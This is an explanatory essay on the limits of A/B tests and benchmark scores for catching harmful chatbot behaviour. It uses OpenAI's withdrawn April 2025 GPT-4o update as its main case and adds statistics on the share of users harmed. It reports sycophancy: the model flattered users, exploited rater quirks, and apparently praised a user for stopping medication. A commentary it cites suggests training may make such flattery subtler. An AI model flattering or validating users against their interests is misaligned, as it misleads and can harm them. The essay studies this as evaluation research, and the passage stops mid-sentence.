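# What aggregate A/B tests and benchmark scores cannot detect about AI model behavior

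## How A/B tests and benchmarks are used before a release

A company that runs a chatbot replaces its model every few months, and it relies mostly on two kinds of test to judge whether the new version is better than the old one. An A/B test randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares the two groups. An offline evaluation runs each version on a fixed set of prompts, without live users; a benchmark is a standardized offline evaluation. Both kinds of test produce aggregate metrics, which are single numbers that summarize many users or responses, such as the share of users who come back the next day or the percentage of answers that are correct.

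A new model version can do well on both A/B tests and benchmarks and still harm some of the people who use it. The harm may be a severe but very rare failure, or it may affect only a small group, build over months, or arise only in situations that nobody tested. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after good test results. It withdrew the update within days because the model was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of truth or their interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a model can learn to exploit quirks in the people who rate its answers, which makes its answers look preferable without being any better.

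### From training to release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem of that update, describes the steps from training to release. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, calls OpenAI's review steps standard practice. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe a broadly similar process at Meta, which built fifteen versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

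To make an update, the developer starts with a base model that has already learned from a very large body of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. The developer then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, each response receives a rating, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The ratings come from scores called reward signals. OpenAI combines several of these, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published rules for its models' behavior, and whether users like it.

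At Meta, the main reward signal came from annotators who compared two responses and picked the more engaging one. A separate reward model learned to give each response a score $r$ such that the chance of an annotator preferring response A to response B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means about a 73 percent chance. Other models predicted how users would react to a response, such as whether they would write again within ten minutes or click a thumbs-up.

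The finished candidate then goes through offline evaluations. At OpenAI, these cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. Safety evaluations can stop a launch. In early 2025 they mainly covered direct harm by malicious users and questions on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to block releases. For larger launches, it brings in red-teamers, people who attack a model to provoke failures. Its recent releases follow a similar pattern. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship, OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor on difficult requests from real users' conversations and from human red-teamers.

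Expert testers also talk with the candidate model, in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks". The testers are experienced model designers who judge whether the responses feel helpful and respectful, so the process openly relies partly on taste.

The A/B test gives the new version to real users. OpenAI gives it to a small number of them, while Meta usually assigned 10 percent of traffic to the new model and 10 percent to the current one for seven days. Offline scores can determine which candidates reach this test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that, for the April 2025 update, OpenAI's engineers made many versions and A/B tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. A fault that no offline test measured would not have counted against a candidate in that first selection.

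After testing, people weigh the results and decide whether to release the model. Lambert estimates that they have hundreds of signals to consider, and he thinks researchers and engineers tend to trust measurements over gut feelings. OpenAI has promised to let qualitative doubts about a model's behavior block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

### What random assignment establishes

In an A/B test, chance alone decides which version each user gets, so the two groups are alike on average in age, habits and everything else, including things nobody recorded. If a difference between them is too large to be luck, it comes from the model. If users chose their own version instead, a higher return rate among those who picked the new one would be weak evidence that the model caused it, since people who try new versions are probably keener to begin with. *Leveraging covariate adjustments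 at scale in online A/B testing* (2023) calls randomization the key technical device behind causal conclusions from an experiment.

The quantity that the test estimates has an exact definition. Each user $i$ has two potential outcomes, $Y_i(1)$ with the new version and $Y_i(0)$ with the old one. The effect on that user is $Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)$. The average treatment effect is the mean of these differences over everyone in the test. Take ten invented users, and count the days in one week on which each of them opens the chatbot:

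| User | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| New version | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Effect | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −3 | +0.5 |

The average treatment effect is half a day per week in favor of the new version, although user 10 comes back three days less.

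No real experiment yields this table, because each user gets only one of the two versions. Statisticians call this the "fundamental problem of causal inference", as *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (2018) notes. Say that chance gives the new version to users 1, 4, 6, 8 and 10, who average 4.2 days, and the old version to the other five, who average 3.0. The developer's estimate is then +1.2 days, well above the truth. If the two groups had swapped places, the estimate would have been −0.2. Those two estimates average to exactly +0.5, and so do the estimates from any other split into fives and its mirror image. The difference between group means is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average treatment effect: any single draw may be off, but the draws have no tendency to err in one direction, and with many thousands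 of users the error becomes small. (This assumes that everyone in a group gets the same version and that one user's version does not affect another user's outcome.)

The new version's effect on User 10 is harder to work out from the log. In the first split, this person gets the new version and comes back on two days. The log doesn't show that they would have come back on five days with the old version.

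A/B tests do measure the average well, though, and they can expose mistakes that an offline score would miss. For example, the reward model scored responses from Meta's twelfth version higher than those from the previous version in 70.7 percent of comparisons on prompts from real users, while successful versions typically won 50 to 65 percent. In the A/B test, one measure of engagement barely moved and the other fell by 2.9 percent. Training had pushed the model toward responses that the reward model overrated. Nie and colleagues now treat an unusually high win rate as a warning.

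### What the usual outcomes record

An A/B test can show that the new version changed an outcome. Whether the change is good for anyone depends on which outcome developers measure, and they tend to choose ones that are easy to log.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a reaction to one response, from the minority of users who click. OpenAI considers a thumbs-down informative because it usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret. Lambert has long wondered who regularly clicks it, and is not surprised that it correlates with responses that bait users into staying. A side-by-side preference records which of two answers a user picks. This comparison is cleaner because the same person judges both answers, but they choose before acting on either one, so they don't yet know whether the advice was sound.

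By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) interprets return visits as a sign that people find the product useful enough to come back to. This is often true. But people also return every day when they are growing emotionally reliant on the chatbot in a way that displaces relationships, obligations or well-being, and the logs record their visits the same way. The post partly acknowledges this problem and says OpenAI is working on measures of long-term usefulness that go beyond whether a user liked an answer in the moment.

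Each of Meta's two headline metrics reduces such records to one number. For "engagement breadth", the team gives each user a 1 for every period of the test week in which they engaged at all and a 0 for every other period, averages each user's marks, and then averages across users. "Engagement depth" is the mean amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. A user who doesn't engage all week counts as a zero in breadth and is excluded from depth.

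Some of these outcomes are also training targets. Meta used its predictions of thumbs-up clicks and of continued chatting to select training examples, and the April 2025 update to GPT-4o had a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. When a developer trains a model to earn approval, later approval from users shows that the training worked, but it is weak evidence that the users are better off. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) shows how closely a training signal can track an A/B test result. Across ten model versions, an offline score that predicted "love" reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in love reactions in live A/B tests. The paper recommends using the score to block releases that would lower user satisfaction, but cautions that slow outcomes such as user retention are much harder to model.

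### How a benchmark score is made

A benchmark needs prompts, a grader and a rule for combining the grades. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a typical one. OpenAI ran each model on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could draw out a bad response, then scored the responses for sycophancy. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training the new model, so some improvement was to be expected. The live figures are more persuasive. In a random sample of responses from early A/B tests, sycophancy was less prevalent than with GPT-4o, by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paid users.

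The grader is often another language model, and its errors affect the score. When OpenAI had people check its grader for factual accuracy, they agreed with it 75 percent of the time. OpenAI looked into the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. The score also depends on how the grader's judgments are combined. Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-main had a 26 percent lower rate of errors per factual claim and 44 percent fewer responses with at least one major error. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so a reader who sees only one will not know the other.

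Averaging also hides how the results are distributed. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mean flattery score of 0.05 could come from a trace of flattery in every answer or from complete capitulation in one answer out of twenty. In October 2026 OpenAI made the model behind the free version of ChatGPT briefer and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reported that its overall score on MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's test of mental-health situations, fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* describes what appears to be the same benchmark, which was developed with advice from more than 80 licensed experts and grades whether a model asks the right questions, recognizes urgency and points users to human help. The three-point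 drop is probably more than noise, but it could reflect slightly thinner answers everywhere or a sharp decline only in recognizing urgency, and the difference would matter a great deal to a person in crisis.

A benchmark gives both versions the same prompts, whereas in an A/B test users write their own, and what they write depends on the answers they have been getting. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, shows that the two methods therefore estimate different quantities and can rank two models in opposite orders. In her example, users first ask for a routine email. Both models produce a usable draft 90 percent of the time, but the new model's drafts are mostly excellent and the old model's mostly generic. Users who get an excellent draft come back with a difficult request, and users who get a generic one make another routine request. The new model succeeds on 70 percent of difficult requests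 and the old one on 30 percent. Because the new model gets many more difficult requests, its success rate over both rounds is 81.1 percent, against 86.65 percent for the old model. A benchmark with equal numbers of routine and difficult prompts would put the new model ahead, 80 percent to 60. Li points out that a model can also raise its success rate by steering users toward easier requests. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) concludes that an offline score can guide priorities only if someone has measured how it relates to what happens online.

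### Three ways a test can miss a harm

The simplest way for a test to miss a harm is to have no measure of it. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation among its release checks in April 2025. Nie and colleagues list the main response characteristics that Meta monitored, including length, emoji, positive sentiment, preachiness and wrongful refusals. None of these measures sycophancy or emotional reliance, although Meta ran separate safety checks. The test may well include the users who are harmed, and the conversations that harm them, while every recorded metric stays flat or rises.

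A test can also measure the right thing but contain too few cases of it. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it said that emotional dependency and mental distress were hard to measure, partly because they were important but appeared to be rare.

A test can also miss harm that falls outside its users, prompts or time span. A seven-day experiment, for example, can't detect harm that first appears on the eighth day. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Lambert makes a similar point about memory, which carries facts about a user from one conversation to the next. Memory may worsen sycophancy for some users and change nothing for most, and a developer would need test personas covering all of normal use to find out which users it affects.

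These problems have different remedies. Adding users helps when a test has too few cases, but not when it lacks a needed measure or is too short.

| Kind of harm | Main way a test misses it | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Rare severe failures | Too few cases | A failure in one conversation out of 100,000 will probably not occur at all in a test of 10,000 |
| Harm to small groups | No measure of the group's own outcome; too few cases once the developer separates the group out | User 10 in the table of ten users |
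| Harm that builds slowly | Outside the time span | Emotional reliance that develops in the second month, after a seven-day test |
| Behavior in situations the test does not contain | Outside the prompts or users | Advice in a personal crisis, from a model that the developer tested on mathematics, coding and ordinary chat |

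## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case of a launch that lacked a measure of the harm it caused. OpenAI published a detailed post-mortem on May 2, a week after the release. That November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reconstructed the decision in detail for the New York Times (reprinted in the Khaleej Times). The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

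### From many candidates to one release

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of GPT-4o for this update, each with a slightly different training recipe. They wanted a model that was better at science, coding and fuzzier things such as intuition, and they were also working on its memory. OpenAI often tests small training changes separately, then combines them into a single model and evaluates it for launch.

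One candidate, which employees came to call HH, stood out among the few that reached the A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH also went through a vibe check by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. According to a member of that team, HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good evaluation and A/B results over some testers' subjective objection. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users.

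The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. The April 25 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions better problem-solving in technical subjects, better timing in saving memories, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive. Users immediately complained about flattery. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes a more worrying screenshot, in which the chatbot appeared to tell a user it was proud of them for deciding to come off their medication.

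OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday, Fortune reported, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the rollback was complete for free users and that paid users should see it later that day.

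### What each test found

| Check | Result for HH | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including on behavior | Any measure that tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Among the highest-scoring candidates | Ordinary users who ask for nothing harmful and get bad advice because it pleases them |
| A/B test | Users preferred its answers and returned more often | A way to tell useful answers from flattering ones |
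| Expert testers | Felt slightly off | A number to compare with the A/B result, and a formal way to block the launch |

OpenAI could have had a test for sycophancy before the update. Its published rules for model behavior already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic, a competitor, had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI also had researchers studying emotional reliance and mirroring, a model's habit of reflecting users back to themselves, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company mainly concluded after the rollback that it urgently needed sycophancy tests, which were already in development.

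A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the only thing missing in April was a grade for sycophancy. The post-mortem does not give the test's size or length, but both groups were producing conversations that OpenAI could have sampled and graded, as it did for GPT-5 three months later.

The average user may well have liked HH, as the A/B test indicated, even though OpenAI withdrew it. The complaints that came within two days were from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's "most vocal users", who are not a random sample. Neither account reports that average approval or return visits fell after the launch.

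### Why the model became sycophantic

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement after the rollback, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The more detailed post-mortem describes a combination of changes, including the thumbs-up reward signal, that made more use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

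An invented example shows how two harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose that a model can give a frank answer or a flattering one, and that training favors whichever has the higher total reward. The frank answer leads by 0.2 on the primary signal. The flattering answer leads by 0.5 on the thumbs-up signal, to which the developer gives a weight of 0.2. If the developer adds only the thumbs-up signal, the frank answer still leads:

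$$0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$$

Now suppose that a different change, on its own, narrows the frank answer's lead on the primary signal from 0.2 to 0.08. The frank answer still wins. With both changes at once, it loses:

$$0.08 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = -0.02$$

Training then pushes the model toward flattery, although testing the two changes separately would have shown that it still tended to give frank answers. This explains how the fault arose but not how it got through testing, because OpenAI also tested the combined model, and a sycophancy score at that stage could have exposed the fault.

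The explanation is also tentative. OpenAI calls it an early assessment and writes that each change "may have played a part". Its post-mortem reports no experiment in which the company removed one change, retrained the model and measured the flattery again. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. In the employees' simpler account in the New York Times, various teams examined what had gone into HH and concluded that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was surprised that OpenAI was apparently using thumbs-up data in this way for the first time, after collecting it for a couple of years.

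Removing the thumbs-up signal would not necessarily remove sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in several model families. On a test of social sycophancy, which includes behavior such as excessive validation and reluctance to give direct advice, the largest increase generally came when developers trained the model on examples of good answers, before any reinforcement learning. Models already tended to accept a user's framing of a problem before that stage. The study used GPT-4o only to grade answers, so it can't establish what happened to HH. But OpenAI's updates also include this kind of training, and OpenAI has not discussed in its account of April 2025 whether it contributed.

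### Whether anyone named the problem

The two accounts disagree about what the testers told the company. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. It says some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

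Both accounts could be literally true. The testers may have discussed sycophancy on Slack while their formal feedback mentioned only tone, and OpenAI acknowledges having discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Each account also has a weakness. OpenAI was explaining its own mistake in public, and some of the newspaper's sources were anonymous and spoke months later, when everyone knew the objection had been right.

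The disagreement matters because it affects how reasonable the decision was. If testers told OpenAI only that something felt off, it had little to investigate, and letting a good A/B result decide was fairly natural. If they said that the model flattered users, OpenAI could have checked that claim by grading a few hundred responses before release. It would also have had reason to distrust the A/B result, since flattery is a plausible cause of higher approval. Willison thinks the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. This seems right if the testers were specific, but somewhat harsh if they weren't.

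### The version that came back

OpenAI restored GG, a version it had released in late March, and described it as having "more balanced responses". Altman had posted on April 27 that the "last couple of" GPT-4o updates were too sycophantic and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that those updates included GG. OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

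GG had also looked good before its release. OpenAI wrote in its March 27 release notes that early testers found the model better at understanding what people meant. Willison reported the same day that it had just taken second place on LM Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by having people choose between two anonymous answers.

OpenAI's A/B test presumably compared HH with GG, which was the current version at the time. A fault that both versions share largely cancels out in such a comparison. If 10 percent of GG's responses and 15 percent of HH's were sycophantic, a perfect measure of sycophancy would have shown an increase of five points. That would have given OpenAI a reason to reject HH, but the comparison by itself would not have shown that GG also had a problem. Withdrawing HH would have returned the rate to 10 percent.

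OpenAI also adjusted the restored model's system prompt. But it later wrote in GPT-5's system card, the safety report published with the model, that changing a system prompt affects a model's output less than further training does. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025.

### What one case can establish

The episode shows that a model can do well on a company's offline tests, win its A/B test and still have a fault serious enough for the company to withdraw it within days. It also shows in some detail how this can happen. A training change rewarded the model for winning users' approval, the tests measured that approval, and the company relied on those tests when it decided to release the model.

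This episode is very weak evidence of how often expert testers are right. Estimating that would require counting, across many launches, how often testers objected to a model that turned out to be fine and how often they approved one that turned out to be harmful. Neither account provides these counts. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and the testers' doubts about HH became public because that launch went wrong. Testers may have missed the problem in GG, although the "early testers" in OpenAI's notes were not necessarily the Model Behavior team.

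The fault was also unusually visible. People could recognize HH's flattery in a single screenshot and share it. A model that flattered more subtly, or flattered only a few people, might never have prompted a rollback or a post-mortem.

The amount of harm is also unknown. HH was available to everyone for roughly four days, when, according to OpenAI, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a very small rate of harm could have affected many people. Screenshots show what the model wrote, but not whether anyone stopped taking their medication. The cases of users in crisis that the New York Times collected don't measure HH's effect either, because ChatGPT was sycophantic for months before and after those four days.

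### What OpenAI promised and what it later measured

OpenAI promised to let doubts about a model's behavior block a launch and to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users could try some models early and give direct feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In its first statement, OpenAI had also said it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction.

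The public record shows some follow-through by OpenAI. In June 2025 it withdrew an update to o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. This time the company's own monitoring found the problem, but only after the model had reached users. The release notes have become more informative, though the entry for a February 2026 change to GPT-5.2's tone lists only improvements. Commercial pressure also remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5 percent increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

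The GPT-5 card of August 2025 included the sycophancy measurements that had been missing in April. OpenAI reported an improvement in ChatGPT's fast default model and a score of 0.040 for the slower reasoning version, the best of the models it compared. Sycophancy fell by roughly 70 percent in early A/B tests, but the card gives no absolute rates, so the fall could have been from 10 percent of responses to about 3, or from 1 percent to about 0.3. That comparison was with the most recent GPT-4o, not HH, so it doesn't show how sycophantic HH had been.

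OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to lower its sycophancy score, and *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, argues that training against one particular kind of bad behavior can teach a model to do it less noticeably. It accepts that subtler flattery is a large improvement on GPT-4o in the short term but predicts that the approach will fail in the long run. The fall in measured sycophancy in the A/B tests shows that the improvement carried over to real conversations, but a grader could miss subtle flattery there too.

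Later cards turned to related harms. For OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published in October 2025, the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and created new evaluations for emotional reliance and for conversations in which users show signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives the results for three successive versions of the fast model. Each score is the share of responses that did not violate OpenAI's policies:

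| Evaluation | GPT-5 Instant, August 15 | GPT-5 Instant, October 3 | GPT-5.1 Instant, November 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.251 | 0.944 | 0.883 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.688 | 0.986 | 0.945 |

OpenAI built these tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, so the scores are much lower than they would be in ordinary use. The August scores are still notable because OpenAI had just reported a large reduction in sycophancy for GPT-5, yet a version from about a week later failed three-quarters of the mental health test. A company that fixed only the fault it had already discovered would have missed these failures.

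The last column shows a partial reversal. On emotional reliance, the failure rate nearly quadrupled, from 1.4 percent to 5.5 percent, although the score fell by only about four points. The A/B test also suggested that GPT-5.1 Instant was worse than the October version, but with low statistical confidence. OpenAI said the estimates had wide error bars because undesired responses were so rare and its A/B tests so small. It released the model and promised to investigate.

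The GPT-5.1 card has no sycophancy score, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August 2026 card for the new default models in ChatGPT, has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy internally, as it said it would, but outsiders cannot use these two cards to check whether the problem of April 2025 has returned. A measure of emotional reliance is not a substitute, because a model can flatter someone into a bad investment in one conversation without that person becoming attached to it.

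The tests have become more realistic. In the card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI also estimated rates of disallowed content on messages that resembled ordinary user traffic. For the August 2026 models, it used simulated users who responded to what the model wrote over long conversations, and it graded every response instead of only the last. The share of acceptable responses about self-harm fell from 0.967 for the previous default model to 0.901 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop that tripled the failure rate. In live tests, however, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses.

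OpenAI's 2025 promise to block launches even when A/B results were good covered proxy measurements such as these. The company released GPT-5.6 Sol and said it would monitor the model and investigate why the tests disagreed. This may have been sound, since the simulated users were deliberately difficult and may not represent real ones. But OpenAI published no figures for the live result, and it had already acknowledged in its GPT-5.1 card that such measurements are imprecise when the responses in question are rare.

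## How a positive average can conceal harm to a minority

In the invented example of ten users, the new version of a chatbot raised return visits by an average of half a day per week, but user 10 came back three fewer days. Suppose the developer knew all twenty numbers but not which belonged to the same person. The users come back on 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 days under the old version, and on 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 7 days under the new one. If the developer pairs the two lists in that order, nobody is worse off. In another pairing, seven of the ten are worse off. Every pairing gives the same average gain, and the developer cannot tell from the lists that only one user was actually worse off.

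Even a very large A/B test gives the developer only two lists like these, because each user gets only one version.

### The fraction negatively affected

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, studies the quantity that the two lists leave open. The fraction negatively affected, or FNA, is the share of users who do worse under the new version than they would have done under the old one. Take an outcome with only two values, such as whether a user returns the following week, and write 1 for a return and 0 for no return. Then

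$$\text{FNA} = P\big(Y(0)=1 \text{ and } Y(1)=0\big)$$

where $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$ are, as before, the same user's outcomes with the old and new versions, and $P$ is the probability for a user picked at random.

The average treatment effect can be calculated from the two return rates, but the FNA depends on both outcomes for the same person. Kallus proves that even unlimited data generally cannot determine the FNA, because adding users makes each return rate more precise but never shows both outcomes for any one person. The exceptions are extreme cases, such as when nobody in a group returned under the old version, so the new version can't have driven any of them away.

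Giving each person one version this week and the other next week would not fully solve the problem, because the two weeks differ in other ways and what happens in the first can carry over into the second. For example, someone who acted on dangerous advice in the first week would not start the second in the same position.

Suppose that an A/B test shows the return rate rising from 50 percent to 52 percent. Both of these populations, described in percentages of all users, would produce that result:

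| Type of user | Nobody worse off | As many as possible worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Returns under either version | 50 | 2 |
| Returns only under the old version | 0 | 48 |
| Returns only under the new version | 2 | 50 |
| Returns under neither version | 48 | 0 |

The update is harmless in the first population, but in the second it drives away nearly half of all users and attracts slightly more than it loses. The test result fits both populations equally well. The second is hard to believe for a routine update, but only because of what we already know about chatbots and people. An analyst could get a single number by assuming that the new version makes nobody worse off, but whether it does is what the analyst is trying to find out.

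### What the data can rule out

Although the FNA has no single computable value, Kallus derives the narrowest range that the data allow:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{\mu_0(X)-\mu_1(X),\,0\}\big] \;\le\; \text{FNA} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\mu_0(X),\,1-\mu_1(X)\}\big]$$

Here $X$ is the set of traits the developer recorded about a user before the test, such as age group or past use. Among users with those traits, the return rate is $\mu_0(X)$ for those who got the old version and $\mu_1(X)$ for those who got the new one. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over all users, so each group counts in proportion to its size.

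The lower bound comes from the groups whose return rate fell. If a group's rate falls by 15 points, at least 15 percent of its members must have stopped returning because of the change. If the rate rose or stayed level, the change may have harmed nobody in the group, so the group contributes zero. For the upper bound, a user who is worse off would return under the old version but not under the new one. The share of such users in a group can't exceed the share who would return under the old version, $\mu_0(X)$, or the share who would not return under the new one, $1-\mu_1(X)$, so the upper bound for the group is the smaller of the two.

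With no traits, everyone is in one group. The lower bound is the larger of 50 − 52 and 0, which is 0. The upper bound is the smaller of 50 and 100 − 52, which is 48 percent. The two populations in the table match these bounds, and every value between them is also possible.

Now suppose the developer can identify 2 percent of users whose return rate fell from 60 percent to 45 percent, while the overall rates are still 50 and 52 percent. Everyone else's rate rose, so only this group adds to the lower bound, which is now 0.02 × 0.15, or 0.3 percent of all users. This proves that the update made some people worse off. At 500 million weekly users, the number ChatGPT had in April 2025, that would be at least 1.5 million people.

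The upper bound stays at 48 percent in this example unless the developer knows user traits that predict who returns. Suppose half of users are regulars, whose return rate rises from 95 to 97 percent, and half are occasional visitors, whose rate rises from 5 to 7 percent. The overall rates are again 50 and 52 percent. But at most 3 percent of the regulars can be worse off, because the other 97 percent return under the new version. At most 5 percent of the occasional visitors can be worse off, because only 5 percent returned under the old one. The upper bound therefore falls to 4 percent of all users.

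Kallus applied the method to a French experiment that measured whether unemployed people found a job within six months. Replacing private job counseling with public counseling had a slightly positive average effect. Without data on participants' traits, the lower bound on the fraction harmed was zero. Using traits recorded before the program raised both the lower bound and its confidence limit above zero, even though the traits were not very informative. Some people who remained unemployed under public counseling would therefore have found work under private counseling.

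### When the important trait is missing

The 0.3 percent in the chatbot example depended on the developer's being able to single out exactly the right users. A rougher grouping mixes them with people who benefit, and the gains offset the losses before the formula can count them:

| Group that the developer can single out | Change in the group's return rate | Lower bound on the share of all users worse off |
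|---|---|---|
| Exactly the 2 percent who do worse on average | −15 points | 0.30% |
| 10 percent of users, including those 2 percent | −1.1 points | 0.11% |
| 20 percent of users, including those 2 percent | +0.6 points | 0 |
| None | +2 points | 0 |

The same people are harmed in every row. With the rough 20 percent grouping, the developer's subgroup report would look reassuring because it would show average gains in both groups. Splitting users by country or device would probably not reveal the harm either if vulnerable people are spread evenly across both.

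Even a perfect grouping does not identify which individuals were harmed. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a subgroup's average effect is still a difference between two averages and does not show how any one person was affected. Among the 2 percent, a fall in the return rate from 60 to 45 percent could mean that 15 percent of them stopped returning and nobody started, or that 55 percent stopped and 40 percent started.

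Yan and colleagues also show that a total count of harm can hide offsetting effects. They separate a treatment's direct effect from its effect through something else it changes, such as toxicity in the case of a cancer drug. For a chatbot, better advice might improve a person's week directly, while longer conversations reduce their sleep. If the two effects cancel, the person does not count toward the total FNA, even though a developer could have kept the better advice and shortened the conversations. Even a randomized trial can only partly determine the fraction of people harmed by each effect.

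### Whether the fraction should affect the decision

Some statisticians doubt that a decision should depend on the fraction negatively affected (FNA). *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) describes the dispute in medicine. Mueller and Pearl argue that a doctor should consider both the probability that a treatment benefits the patient and the probability that it harms them. The average effect is only the difference between the two. Critics object that this idea of harm treats withholding treatment as the default, and that when the data give only a range for these probabilities, something other than the data has to resolve the ambiguity.

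The first objection is partly right for chatbots, where the default is the old version. If both versions flatter a person into the same bad decision, the FNA does not count that person as negatively affected, but it does count someone who benefits slightly less from a good new version than from the old one. The FNA also ignores how much each person loses. But the average treatment effect also uses the old version as its default, and a small gain for many people can cancel a severe loss for a few in the average.

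The second objection can matter a great deal in practice. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* gives a formula for the largest harm aversion, $\lambda^*$, at which a treatment is still justified in the worst case:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{average treatment effect}}{\text{upper bound on the share harmed}}$$

Harm aversion is the extra weight given to each person harmed, beyond their weight in the average. The threshold $\lambda^*$ is the highest harm aversion at which a developer that allows for the worst case could still release the update. With return rates of 50 and 52 percent and no data on user traits, $\lambda^*$ is 2/48, or about 0.04, so the developer could release the update only if it counted one user who loses as at most 1.04 users who gain. When the developer can separate regulars from occasional visitors, $\lambda^*$ rises to 2/4 and each loss can count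 as up to 1.5 gains, so better records can justify a release as well as block one.

### Dilution

The examples so far assume that the developer knows the return rates exactly, but in a real test, random variation can hide the effect on a small group. Suppose a new version lowers the return rate by 20 percentage points among 0.15 percent of users and affects nobody else. (OpenAI has estimated that about this share of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.) The overall rate falls by 0.0015 × 20, or 0.03 percentage points.

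*All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives a common rule for the number of users, $n$, that each arm of a test needs:

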